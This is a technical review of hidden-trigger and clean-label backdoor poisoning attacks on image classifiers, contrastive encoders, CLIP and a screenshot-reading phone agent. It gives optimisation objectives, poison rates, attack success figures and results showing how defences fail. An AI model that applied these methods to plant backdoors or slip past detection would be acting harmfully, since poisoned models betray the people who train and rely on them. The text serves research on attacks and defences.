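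Later descriptions sometimes blur the difference between optimising the poisoned images and optimising the trigger. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) defines clean-label attacks as ones in which "the trigger is engineered to alter feature representations", and counts hidden-trigger attacks among them. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks that match features or gradients from attacks such as Narcissus that optimise the trigger directly.

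### Matching the features of a patched image

The attack assumes that the victim downloads a pretrained network and trains only the last layer on new images. The other layers stay fixed and turn each image into a list of numbers, its features, which are the last layer's only input. The attacker picks a source class and a target class, and wants the network to classify source-class images as the target class when they carry the patch.

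Each poisoned image starts as a photograph $x_t$ from the target class. The attacker pastes the patch on a photograph from the source class, which gives $\tilde{x}_s$, and then looks for an image $z$ that has nearly the same features as $\tilde{x}_s$ but still looks like $x_t$:

$$\min_{z}\; \big\lVert f(z) - f(\tilde{x}_s) \big\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert z - x_t \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

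Here $f$ is the fixed layers and $\epsilon$ is usually 16 brightness levels out of 255. Projected gradient descent solves the problem.

In one pair that Saha and colleagues tested, the source class was slot machines and the target class was Australian terriers. A poisoned image looks like a terrier and has the correct label, but its features are close to those of a slot machine with a patch on it. When the victim trains the last layer, that layer learns to assign such features to the terrier class. For that layer, the poisoned data is almost the same as in BadNets, where the attacker labels patched slot machines as terriers.

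The method adapts feature collision, an attack that Shafahi and colleagues published in 2018. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, write its objective as

$$\min_{x}\; \big\lVert f(x) - f(x_{\text{test}}) \big\rVert_2^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - x_b \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $x_b$ is the photograph the attacker alters and $x_{\text{test}}$ is one particular picture that the network should later misclassify. There is no trigger, so the attack works only on that picture. Saha and colleagues replaced the picture with patched source images and the penalty with a hard limit on each pixel.

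### Why faint changes are enough

A faint change can shift the features as much as a bright patch because it covers far more pixels. Suppose that one feature is a weighted sum of the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values. The attacker can raise each value that has a positive weight by 16/255 and lower each of the others by the same amount, which shifts the feature by

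$$150{,}528 \times \tfrac{16}{255} \times 0.001 \approx 9.4 .$$

A 30×30 colour patch covers 2,700 values. Changing every value by the full range from black to white, each in the most favourable direction, would shift the feature by only 2.7. A patch of random colours would shift it less, because some changes would cancel out.

In this example, changes of 5 levels would be enough to match the strongest possible patch. In experiments by Saha and colleagues, the attack was also nearly as strong when they lowered the limit from 16 levels to 8. The backdoored classifier's accuracy on patched images rose only from 43.7% to 46.0%.

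Real networks are not linear, and the attacker must match thousands of features at once with the same pixels, so the true margin is smaller. The margin also depends on image size. On CIFAR-10, an 8×8 patch covers 6.25% of the pixels, and a change of 16 levels is 6.27% of the brightness range. By the same calculation, both can shift a feature by about 0.19, so the faint change has no advantage over the strongest possible patch.

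### Covering many images and positions

With one poisoned image made from one patched photograph, the backdoor might work only on that photograph with the patch in that place. Saha and colleagues wanted it to work on new source images and with the patch anywhere, so they optimised many poisoned images together:

1. The attacker takes $K$ photographs from the target class as the starting points for the poisoned images.
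2. The attacker picks $K$ source photographs at random and pastes the patch on each at a random position.
3. The attacker pairs each poisoned image with a patched photograph that has similar features, using every photograph once.
4. One step of projected gradient descent reduces the total distance between the features of the pairs.
5. The attacker returns to step 2 with new photographs and positions, until the loss is low.

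Without the one-to-one rule, the poisoned images might all gather around a few patched photographs that are easy to match. Saha and colleagues gave each poisoned image in turn the nearest photograph still available, which is faster than using an exact method to find the best pairing. Because the photographs and patch positions change at every step, the poisoned images move towards the features that patched source images have in common. Making 100 poisoned images took about five minutes on one graphics card.

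### Results on pairs of ImageNet classes

Saha and colleagues tested the attack on ten random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class, they used 200 photographs to make the poison, 800 others to train the victim's classifier and 100 to test it. The victim used AlexNet, an early image classifier, and retrained its last layer to tell the two classes apart. The attacker made 400 poisoned images and added the 100 with the lowest loss to the 800 clean images of the target class. Saha and colleagues report a poison rate of about 12.5%, which is 100 divided by 800. The poisoned images made up 11.1% of the target class after they were added, and 5.9% of all the training data.

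The poisoned classifier labelled 98.2% of clean test images correctly, compared with 99.3% for a classifier trained without poison. The poisoned classifier's accuracy fell to 43.7% on source images with the patch at random positions. With only two classes, every misclassified source image is labelled as the target class, so the ASR was about 56%. The unpoisoned classifier labelled 98.7% of the same patched images correctly, so the patch had almost no effect without the backdoor.

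The comparison with BadNets shows how little the attacker gave up by hiding the trigger. The table gives accuracy on patched source images, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Poisoned images | BadNets, visible patch and wrong labels | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 42.4% | 43.7% |
| 200 | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| 400 | 22.3% | 21.4% |

Patch size mattered more. Accuracy on patched images was 63.0% with a 15×15 patch and 11.8% with a 60×60 patch, although a patch that large sometimes covers the object.

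The attack was weaker with more classes. With 400 poisoned images and a patch that had to work on only one source class, the ASR was 69.3% in a classifier with 20 classes and 36% in one with 1,000. Using 1,000 poisoned images raised the ASR in the 1,000-class classifier to 63.4%. In the 20-class classifier, 400 poisoned images gave an ASR of only 30.7% when the patch had to work on all classes.

Saha and colleagues also tried spectral signatures, a defence that looks for training examples whose features deviate from the rest of their class in a shared direction. For each of the ten pairs, they specified which class contained poison and let the defence remove 135 images from it. It removed none of the 100 poisoned images in eight pairs, and 55 and 8 of them in the other two.

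### Why the attack fails on networks trained from scratch

The poisoned images match patched source images only in the features of the network on which the attacker optimised them. A network trained from random weights develops different features, which represent a poisoned image of a terrier as a terrier with faint noise. The image is correctly labelled, so nothing in the victim's training would lead the network to connect anything in the image with the patch.

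Saha and colleagues saw the start of this problem when they let the victim retrain more layers. They optimised the poison on the features of an earlier layer. Accuracy on patched images was 50.4% when the victim retrained only the last layer and 64.6% when the victim retrained all three layers above that earlier layer.

Schwarzschild and colleagues examined the attack more systematically. They first recreated its CIFAR-10 experiment, with 100 random choices of classes and images, then changed one part of the set-up at a time:

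| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Close to the original: AlexNet, last layer retrained | 69% |
| Features learned on CIFAR-100, a different dataset | 25% |
| ResNet-18, a more modern network, for both attacker and victim | 18% |
| AlexNet pretrained with randomly cropped and flipped images | 11% |
| Poison made on AlexNet, victim uses ResNet-18 | 2% |

The second row shows that the original test was easier than typical reuse of a pretrained network, because the victim had fine-tuned on the dataset that produced the features. People usually apply a pretrained network to a new task. The result in the last row is nearly as bad for the attacker as training from scratch would be, since the attacker has the wrong features from the start.

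Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran a standard benchmark with the victim trained from scratch. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 2.67% of trials. On TinyImageNet, with 250 poisoned images, it never succeeded. The benchmark was harder than the original experiment because it limited changes to 8 levels and the patch to 5×5. But *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the from-scratch test with a limit of 16 levels, and the average ASR was still only 4.09%.

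Witches' Brew, an attack by Geiping and colleagues, did much better in the benchmark, succeeding in 26% of trials on CIFAR-10 and 32% on TinyImageNet. Like feature collision, it has no trigger and targets a single test image, but it matches gradients instead of features.

### Gradient matching

*Sleeper Agent* applies gradient matching to hidden triggers. Suppose the attacker could add patched source images to the training data with the target class as their label. These images would produce a gradient, and training steps along it would plant the backdoor. In a clean-label attack the attacker can't add them, but can alter photographs of the target class until they produce a gradient in the same direction. Souri and colleagues minimise

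$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{poison}} \cdot g_{\text{backdoor}}}{\lVert g_{\text{poison}} \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{backdoor}} \rVert} .$$

Here $g_{\text{poison}}$ is the average gradient of the training loss on the poisoned images with their correct labels, and $g_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the average gradient on patched source images labelled as the target, both with respect to the network's weights. The loss comparing them is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For a model with only two weights, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) give a loss of 0.04, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give a loss of 1.

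The attacker computes both gradients on a surrogate model and updates the pixels of the poisoned images over 250 steps, keeping every change within the limit. This approximates a solution to the bi-level problem without differentiating through a whole training run. The method also suits training from scratch better than feature collision does, because the poisoned images don't need to have particular features at the end of training, as long as they push the weights in the right direction along the way.

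Gradient matching is difficult because the surrogate has one set of weights at a time, while the victim's weights change throughout training. With the patch at random positions and 1% of the training data poisoned, basic gradient matching reached an attack success rate of 33.95% on CIFAR-10. Souri and colleagues improved the method in two ways.

The loss $\mathcal{A}$ measures only the direction of the gradient, so a set of images with well-aligned but tiny gradients would barely affect the victim's weights. The attacker therefore poisons the images of the target class that have the largest gradients on the surrogate. This selection raised the attack success rate to 63.49%.

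The attacker also retrains the surrogate four times during the optimisation, each time on the current poisoned dataset, and continues with the new weights. A surrogate trained only on clean data differs from a victim trained on poisoned data, so without retraining the attacker can fit the poison to the wrong weights. Retraining without image selection gave an ASR of 59.42%, and using both gave 85.27%. Retraining eight times instead of four added only about one percentage point.

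Souri and colleagues compared the poison gradient with the backdoor gradient during the victim's training to check that the poison worked as intended. The two stayed much closer with image selection and retraining than without them.

### How much poison Sleeper Agent needs

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, an 8×8 patch and changes of up to 16 levels. The attacker knew the victim's architecture, ResNet-18, but not its starting weights. All the poisoned images came from the target class:

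| Poisoned images | Share of all training data | Share of target class | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 24.71% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2% | 49.76% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 72.48% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 8% | 81.44% |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | 85.27% |

Even with 500 poisoned images, clean accuracy was 92.16%, compared with 92.31% for an unpoisoned model. The attack's success varied widely between pairs of classes. For some pairs the model misclassified nearly every patched image, while for others the attack had little effect, possibly because a large object still dominates the picture when the patch is on it.

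The limit on pixel changes also had a large effect on the ASR. With 500 poisoned images, lowering the limit from 16 levels to 12 cut the ASR to 63.31%, and a limit of 8 cut it to 37.32%. This drop matters because careful inspectors can sometimes spot changes of 16 levels, as Souri and colleagues acknowledge.

Unlike feature collision, gradient matching does not require poisoned images from the target class. When the attacker chose the images with the largest gradients from all ten classes, the ASR was 41.90% with 1% of the training data poisoned and 66.51% with 3%. Using all classes weakens the attack, but a defender can no longer search only one class for poisoned images.

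### Unknown architectures and ImageNet

When the attacker did not know the victim's architecture, poison made with a single ResNet-18 surrogate had an ASR of 29.10% against MobileNet-V2 and 31.96% against VGG11, two networks with quite different designs. Poison made with two copies each of MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-34 did better, reaching 70.30% against ResNet-18 and 46.48% against VGG11. The ResNet-18 figure is probably higher partly because ResNet-34 is a deeper version of that network. Souri and colleagues also left each of three architectures out of the surrogate group in turn and attacked it, with an average ASR of 53.60%. Hidden-trigger attacks can therefore transfer between architectures, but the attacker has to train several networks and the success rate still drops considerably.

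On the full ImageNet dataset, the attack reached an ASR of 44.00% against ResNet-18 and 41.00% against MobileNet-V2. It poisoned 0.05% of the training data, which Souri and colleagues equate with 500 images. This is a small share of the dataset but well over a third of the target class, because an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 training images. The ASR was 27.33% with 250 poisoned images, and 22% with 500 images but no retraining of the surrogate.

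On ImageNet, the poisoned ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 67.84%, compared with 69.76% for the clean model, a larger gap than on CIFAR-10. The poison may not be the cause of this gap, because the clean figure matches that of a public pretrained model, which was trained differently from the victim.

### Defences against Sleeper Agent

Souri and colleagues tested defences that do not depend on finding the trigger in the training data, using CIFAR-10 with 1% of that data poisoned:

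| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27% | 92.31% |
| Mixup: train on blends of pairs of images | 69.75% | 91.32% |
| STRIP: reject test images whose predicted class survives blending with other images | 62.68% | 92.23% |
| Adversarial training: train on images altered to cause errors | 52.83% | 88.63% |
| Spectral signatures: remove images with unusual features | 37.17% | 89.94% |
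| Activation clustering: remove images whose internal activations form a suspicious group | 15.17% | 72.38% |
| DP-SGD: limit the influence of each example and add noise to training | 13.14% | 70.00% |

Souri and colleagues conclude that defences either fail to stop the attack reliably or lower accuracy too much to be attractive. The last two rows support this, since few users would give up 20 points of accuracy. The spectral signatures result supports it less clearly. That defence cut the ASR by more than half and lowered clean accuracy by only about two points, although it had removed almost no poison in the original hidden-trigger experiments. A backdoor that still works on 37% of patched images is dangerous, but an attacker would have to try more than once.

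Defences that repair or inspect the trained model did no better. After 20 rounds of unlearning, anti-backdoor learning, which had also failed against Narcissus, left an ASR of 59.51%, and clean accuracy had dropped to 64.55%. Adversarial neuron pruning, which removes neurons that small changes to the weights can easily disrupt, lowered the ASR to 27.87% but also reduced accuracy by about 20 points. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs possible triggers from the model, did not flag the backdoored class in any trial.

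### Hidden triggers in 2025 and 2026

*Poison Once, Control Anywhere* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extends gradient matching from image classifiers to phone agents, programs that read screenshots and instructions and then choose actions such as opening an app. The attacker changes only the screenshots in the fine-tuning data, not the text, and alters each pixel by up to 8 levels. The poisoned screenshots produce gradients similar to those of a screenshot that contains the trigger and is paired with an action the attacker chose. When the trigger appears on the screen, the agent may, for example, upload a photograph or call someone despite an instruction not to.

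With 20% of the fine-tuning data poisoned and a small moving ball as the trigger, the agent took the attacker's action on 87.37% of triggered screenshots, compared with 80.49% when 10% was poisoned. At the 20% rate, it behaved correctly on 93.88% of ordinary screenshots, compared with 98.26% for a clean agent. The attack still worked after common changes to the screenshot, with a success rate of 83.49% after JPEG compression and 73.08% after cropping.

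These poison rates are at least ten times as high as the 1% in *Sleeper Agent*, though fine-tuning datasets are often small. The setting is also easier for the attacker because Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the same pretrained model as the victim, and that the victim fine-tunes it by training a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones fixed. The attack is therefore closer to the first hidden-trigger experiments than to attacks on models trained from scratch, although people commonly adapt large public models this way.

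Other researchers have moved towards triggers that are present in the data but imperceptible. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) inserts triggers through the latent space of Stable Diffusion, the compressed form in which the image generator represents pictures. Researchers still use the older methods to test defences. *SAGE* (2026), which cleans training data using verified examples, is tested against the versions of feature collision and gradient matching that target a single picture, at limits of 8, 16 and 22 levels.

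The *Checkerboard* paper questions whether optimising the poison is worthwhile. Its trigger is a faint grid of alternately lighter and darker pixels, which Yang and colleagues derive from a formula without any model or data. On CIFAR-10, with 20 poisoned images and a limit of 10 levels, the grid reached an ASR of 95.72%, compared with 0.70% for *Sleeper Agent*. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 520 poisoned images and a limit of 16 levels, the figures were 83.76% and 0%. Most of the optimised attacks in the comparison took about 17 minutes to 28 hours to generate their poison, while the grid took less than a tenth of a second.

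The CIFAR-10 result for *Sleeper Agent* is not surprising, since the attack had reached only 24.71% with 50 poisoned images and a looser limit. The ImageNet result is harder to explain, because Souri and colleagues obtained 44% on the full dataset with about as many images. Yang and colleagues tested the attack on one pair of classes, and success varies greatly between pairs. They also report results for a test-time trigger either no stronger than the training limit or 1.5 times as strong. If they applied this rule to the patch as well, the patch was far fainter than the solid colours the attack was designed for. The grid, however, appears in every poisoned image, so a search for repeated patterns could find it, unlike a hidden trigger.

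## Optimising triggers for contrastive models

Clean-label attacks on classifiers leave the labels correct but still depend on them, because the label determines which class the network associates with a poisoned image. A contrastive encoder learns from embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to describe images, rather than from labels. The attacker therefore has to move triggered images into the target class's region of the embedding space and rely on the downstream classifier to assign that region to the target class.

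### The contrastive loss

Researchers use the word "views" for the randomly altered copies of an image that contrastive training compares. SimCLR, a widely used training method, compares views with the InfoNCE loss, which Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, give as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot f(x^{+})/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot f(x^{+})/\tau\big) + \sum_{x^{-}} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot f(x^{-})/\tau\big)} .$$

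Here $f$ is the encoder, $x$ and $x^{+}$ are two views of the same image, and each $x^{-}$ is a view of a different image. Each product measures the similarity of two embeddings, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss depends on differences between these similarities.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5, the two views of an image have a similarity of 0.9, and the only other image has a similarity of 0.1. The loss is 0.18, and it rises to 0.60 if the other image's similarity rises to 0.8. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues use "alignment" for the pull between views of one image and "uniformity" for the push between different images. Some methods, such as BYOL and SimSiam, have no term for other images. They instead block the gradient through one of the two views, which Sun and colleagues treat as another way of spreading embeddings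 out.

Alignment helps an attacker who adds a trigger to images of the target class, because each poisoned image contains both the trigger and the target object. Uniformity hinders the attacker, because two poisoned images count as different images, so the loss falls when their embeddings move apart, even though they share a trigger.

### Attacks with fixed triggers

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, reused the randomly coloured patches from the first hidden-trigger attack, but put them in the training data. They pasted a 50×50 patch at random positions on half the images of one target class in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This changed about 650 images, or 0.5% of the training data. They then trained encoders by several methods, and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's embeddings of clean labelled images. To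 measure the attack's success, they counted how many patched test images the classifier wrongly assigned to the target class.

Over ten pairs of target and patch, backdoored encoders produced an average of 461 errors with MoCo v2, 1,442 with BYOL and 830 with MSF. The test set has 5,000 images, 50 of them from the target class, so these counts are ASRs of about 9%, 29% and 17%. Clean encoders produced at most 23 errors on average. Results varied greatly between pairs. BYOL produced 3,682 errors when the target was gas masks and 289 when it was vacuum cleaners. The attack had almost no effect on Jigsaw and RotNet, two older methods that learn from unlabelled images without comparing views, although their clean accuracy was only about 20%.

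Saha and colleagues suggest that the attack works because the trigger, which looks nearly the same in both views, is an easy feature for matching them. The encoder learns to detect it as part of the target class, since it appears nowhere else. Another possible explanation is that random cropping sometimes leaves the trigger in one view and the target object in the other. Saha and colleagues tested this by training MoCo v2 with the trigger in only one of the two views, and the average count fell from 461 to 52, which is evidence against this explanation.

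On the full ImageNet dataset, they poisoned every image of Rottweilers. The five classes that the classifier assigned most often to patched images were all dog breeds, and Rottweiler was only one of them. The attacker had moved the patched images to roughly the right region of the embedding space, but could not control where the later classifier's boundaries would fall.

Captions give the attacker more control. CLIP, an image-text model, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings. To classify a picture without further training, a user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) added a small patch to the corner of unrelated photographs and gave them captions that mentioned the target. With 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset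 of 3 million (0.01%), the attack success rate was about 50%. Pairs of triggered images had an average embedding similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary images.

Even with captions, an attacker controls only which embeddings training brings together, so training could reduce the loss equally well by moving the caption's embedding towards the image's. Moving the embeddings of one kind of triggered image is easier than moving those of many different captions, so Carlini and Terzis used many captions. In some cases, the backdoor worked when users compared images with phrases but failed when they trained a classifier on the embeddings. Carlini and Terzis do not explain this difference.

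CTRL, an attack on encoders trained without captions, uses a trigger that should survive cropping. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, separate an image's brightness from its colour and strengthen two chosen frequencies in the colour channels. This creates a faint repeating pattern over the whole image, so any crop contains part of it. They explain its effect with a simplified model in which the embedding of a triggered image is a mixture, $f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$, of the embedding of the target-class image $x$ and that of the trigger $r$. The similarity of two views is then

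$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*^{+}) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^{+}) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^{+}) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^{+}) + f(r)\cdot f(x^{+})\big].$$

Training raises this sum, and can do so by raising the last term, which brings the trigger's embedding closer to the target class's. The weight of that term, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, is 0.25 when the trigger and the object contribute equally and 0.09 when either contributes 90%. Under this model, a trigger can therefore be too strong as well as too weak, whereas with a classifier a stronger trigger usually makes the backdoor easier to learn.

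With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, CTRL reached an ASR of 85.3% on SimCLR, 61.9% on BYOL and 74.9% on SimSiam. On ImageNet-100 it reached only 20.4% to 39.2%.

### Why fixed triggers often fail

When Sun and colleagues repeated the CTRL attack on CIFAR-10, its ASR on SimCLR was 32.18% instead of 85.3%. They attribute the difference to the victim's training procedure, which produced an encoder with about 90% clean accuracy, compared with about 80% in the original experiment. This is a serious weakness because the attacker cannot choose how the victim trains, and a victim would normally prefer the more accurate encoder.

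Sun and colleagues give two reasons why fixed triggers fail. One is that the random alterations damage the pattern. In the CTRL experiments on SimCLR, a patch placed at random positions had an ASR of 33.2%, while one fixed in the lower right corner had only 10.5%, about chance level for ten classes. Cropping often removes a corner. Blurring also damages finely detailed patterns. When the victim added random blur to SimSiam's training on ImageNet-100, CTRL's ASR fell from 35.62% to 1.04%.

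Sun and colleagues' other reason is uniformity, which pushes poisoned images apart, weakening the link between the trigger and the target class. They measured the similarity between the centre of the triggered images' embeddings and the centre of the target class, relative to the average over all classes. This relative similarity stayed low throughout training for both fixed triggers.

The evidence for this second explanation is less direct. In their 2023 experiments, Li and colleagues attacked SimCLR using a frequency trigger like CTRL's. The triggered images formed a much tighter group than any ordinary class and the attack had an ASR of 98.3%, so uniformity does not always separate triggered images. Sun and colleagues' test of SimCLR's temperature fits their explanation better. Their paper seems to swap the values of this test with those of another. Swapping them back gives an ASR for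 the optimised trigger that rises from 90.88% at a temperature of 0.1 to 96.84% at 0.8. A higher temperature weakens the push between the most similar images, which would help triggered images stay together.

### Simulating the victim's training

Sun and colleagues address both problems by training an encoder of their own and adjusting the trigger until it works on that encoder. A network $g_\varphi$ takes an image and returns it with a faint trigger added. The attacker's problem is

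$$\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[ s\big(f_{\theta^{*}}(a_1(g_\varphi(x))),\, f_{\theta^{*}}(a_2(x_t))\big)\Big] \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(D \cup g_\varphi(D_t),\, \theta\big).$$

Here $s$ measures similarity, $x$ is any clean image, $x_t$ is an image from the target class, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are random alterations such as cropping. $D$ is the clean data and $D_t$ is the set of target-class images that the attacker will poison. The outer problem makes any image with the trigger resemble the target class, and the inner problem is the victim's training on the poisoned data. The attacker solves them by alternating:

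1. The generator adds its current trigger to the target-class images, and the attacker mixes them with the clean data.
2. The attacker trains the surrogate encoder on this mixture for a few steps, using the ordinary contrastive loss.
3. The attacker freezes the encoder, adds triggers to clean images of all classes, and alters them at random as the victim would.
4. Gradient descent changes the generator so that the embeddings of these images move closer to those of target-class images.
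5. The attacker returns to step 1 with the new trigger, and from time to time resets the encoder to random weights.

The gradient in step 4 passes through the random alterations, so a trigger that works only in one corner or only in fine detail scores badly on average. Step 2 exposes the trigger to uniformity, which can push the triggered images away from the target class during training. If it does, the next round of step 4 optimises the trigger to bring them back. The resets stop the generator from adapting to a single encoder. LIRA alternates in the same way, but its attacker delivers the jointly trained model to the victim, whereas this attacker discards the encoder and keeps only the generator.

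### How well the optimised trigger works

Sun and colleagues used SimSiam for the surrogate and limited the trigger to 8 brightness levels out of 255. They poisoned 1% of all the training data in each experiment. On CIFAR-10 this is 500 of the 5,000 images of trucks. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 have 100 classes, so on those datasets the attacker poisoned essentially every image of the target class, apples or nautiluses. The table gives the ASR against encoders trained by three methods:

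| Dataset | Victim's method | Random patch | CTRL | Optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 20.81% | 32.18% | 91.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 17.04% | 23.88% | 94.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 12.89% | 34.76% | 84.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 33.61% | 53.49% | 90.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 41.58% | 85.67% | 92.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimSiam | 10.17% | 64.98% | 86.21% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 6.20% | 46.58% | 96.45% |
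| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 13.86% | 43.16% | 99.82% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 13.10% | 35.62% | 98.58% |

Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an unpoisoned encoder's in most cases. The advantage over CTRL was large except on CIFAR-100 with BYOL, where CTRL's fixed trigger already reached 85.67%.

The trigger also transferred to encoders with other architectures. The ASR ranged from 86.75% to 93.42% across eight convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and was 82.66% against a vision transformer on ImageNet-100. The choice of surrogate method mattered more. When the attacker optimised the trigger with BYOL instead of SimSiam, the ASR on CIFAR-10 ranged from 71.95% to 76.40% across the three victims.

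Sun and colleagues then removed each half of the optimisation separately. Removing the outer problem, which leaves the generator unoptimised, gave an ASR of about 12%, close to chance. Removing the inner problem, which leaves the surrogate untrained on the poisoned data, gave 71.98% on SimCLR, 60.13% on BYOL and 17.44% on SimSiam. Simulating the victim's training therefore improves the attack substantially, and on SimSiam the attack fails without it. Narcissus, which optimises a trigger against a fixed classifier, shows a similar pattern. With a limit of 32 levels, four times that used by Sun and colleagues, it reached 73.01% on SimCLR and 58.64% on BYOL, but 3.48% on SimSiam.

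When the victim added random blur on ImageNet-100, the optimised trigger's ASR was 99.13%, while CTRL's fell to about 1%. This comparison favours the optimised trigger because the attacker had included the same kind of blur in the simulated training. The result shows that an attacker can prepare for an alteration, but not that the trigger would still work under one the attacker had left out.

The optimised trigger changes with the image and covers most of it. For the nautilus target, Sun and colleagues found tentacle-like patterns in the trigger. As with Narcissus, this raises the question of whether the trigger would fool a clean model. They report an ASR near chance for encoders without a backdoor, but do not say which trigger, if any, they applied.

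A defender can try to remove a backdoor by distillation, which trains a new encoder on clean images to reproduce the similarities that the suspect encoder finds between them. Saha and colleagues removed almost all of their patch backdoor this way. With a quarter of the clean data, they cut the number of wrongly assigned images from 1,683 to 38, though clean accuracy fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. Against the optimised trigger, distillation with all of the clean CIFAR-10 training data left an ASR of 81.08%, possibly because the trigger resembles real features of the target class, which the new encoder has to learn anyway. If so, an encoder trained without any poison might also respond to the trigger.

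Other defences did little better. I-BAU cut the ASR from 90.33% to 56.87% but lowered accuracy by more than ten points. ASSET, which is meant to separate poisoned training images from clean ones, flagged 5.39% of the poisoned images and 32.17% of the clean ones, so it was worse than picking images at random.

### Learning the backdoor together with the normal task

Many defences assume that a backdoor is separate from what the model otherwise learns. To test this, Li and colleagues planted the same kinds of trigger in classifiers and in contrastive encoders, usually poisoning 1% of all the training data.

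In classifiers, the loss on poisoned images typically fell to almost zero in the first few rounds of training, well before the loss on clean images. The trigger is simpler than the objects in the images, and the network can learn to predict the label from it alone. In contrastive encoders, both losses fell at a similar pace. The encoder must learn from both the trigger, which has to link the poisoned images to one another, and the objects in those images, which link them to the target class.

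Classifiers and contrastive models also embedded poisoned images differently. Li and colleagues took clean images of the target class, found their nearest embeddings in a mixed sample, and measured the share that belonged to poisoned images, which they call the entanglement ratio. In classifiers, this ratio was about the same as the share for an unrelated class. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, it was around 31%, as high as the share for other clean images of the target class.

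Enlarging the trigger can weaken an attack on a contrastive model. On BYOL, enlarging a square patch from 5 to 10 pixels a side raised the ASR from 34.6% to 65.6%, but at 15 pixels it fell to 2.01%. On SimCLR, it fell from 57.0% at 5 pixels to 0.1% at 10. Classifiers kept an ASR near 100% with large patches. In contrastive models, a large patch dominates the embedding and leaves too little of the target object to connect the patch with the target class, which is consistent with the $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ term in the CTRL model.

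Defences that look for a separate backdoor did much worse on contrastive encoders. With the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, anti-backdoor learning set aside the 1% of training images whose loss fell earliest. This caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in a classifier but only 2.4% in a contrastive encoder. Fine-pruning removed the classifier's backdoor after deleting about 240 neurons, but in the encoder, ASR and clean accuracy fell together until almost no neurons were left.

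Entanglement does not explain every failure, since Neural Cleanse also missed the frequency trigger in classifiers. SCAn tests whether the embeddings of one class are a mixture of two groups. When Li and colleagues allowed it to flag 2% of clean images, it caught 76.7% of images with a patch trigger under contrastive training and 85.5% under supervised training. The gap was wider for the frequency trigger, at 28.0% and 68.0% respectively, so how easily a backdoor is detected depends on the trigger as well as the training method.

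Li and colleagues also found two defences that worked reasonably well. One removes training images whose embeddings form unusually dense groups, as those of the triggered images did. With suitable settings it removed 96.6% of the poisoned images and 10.2% of the clean ones, and the retrained encoder had an ASR of 13.3%. With less suitable settings it missed about a fifth of the poisoned images, and the ASR was 43.8%. The other defence, CLP, deletes parts of the network that react too strongly to small changes in their input. It cut the ASR to 14.3%, with a clean accuracy of 80.4%.

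CLP did not work as well against the optimised trigger. Sun and colleagues tried a wide range of settings, and the ASR stayed high wherever clean accuracy remained acceptable. The ASR was 87.57% in their main test. The density filter may be more promising, because they measured less spread among images with the optimised trigger than among images with a fixed one. A trigger that resists uniformity could make the poisoned images easier to find as a group.

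### Optimised triggers for image-text models

An attacker can optimise a trigger for CLIP by using a caption's embedding as the target. Two different attacks are called BadCLIP. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) describes the one by Liang and colleagues (2024) as using dual-embedding guidance, meaning that both text and image embeddings guide the optimisation. *DEFUSE* (2026) describes its trigger as adversarial noise that combines a high success rate with low visibility. The text encoder provides a target for the gradient that encoders trained only on images lack. Because the attacker can write the phrase a user will compare images with, they know much more precisely where a triggered image's embedding should go.

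The other *BadCLIP* (2023) attacks users who adapt CLIP by prompt learning. These users keep the encoders fixed and train a small network that produces the text prompt for each image. The attacker trains this network together with a trigger $\delta$, which is subject to an $L_\infty$ limit, so that the trigger changes both the image's embedding and the embeddings of the class descriptions. The attacker must control the prompt training but does not alter CLIP itself.

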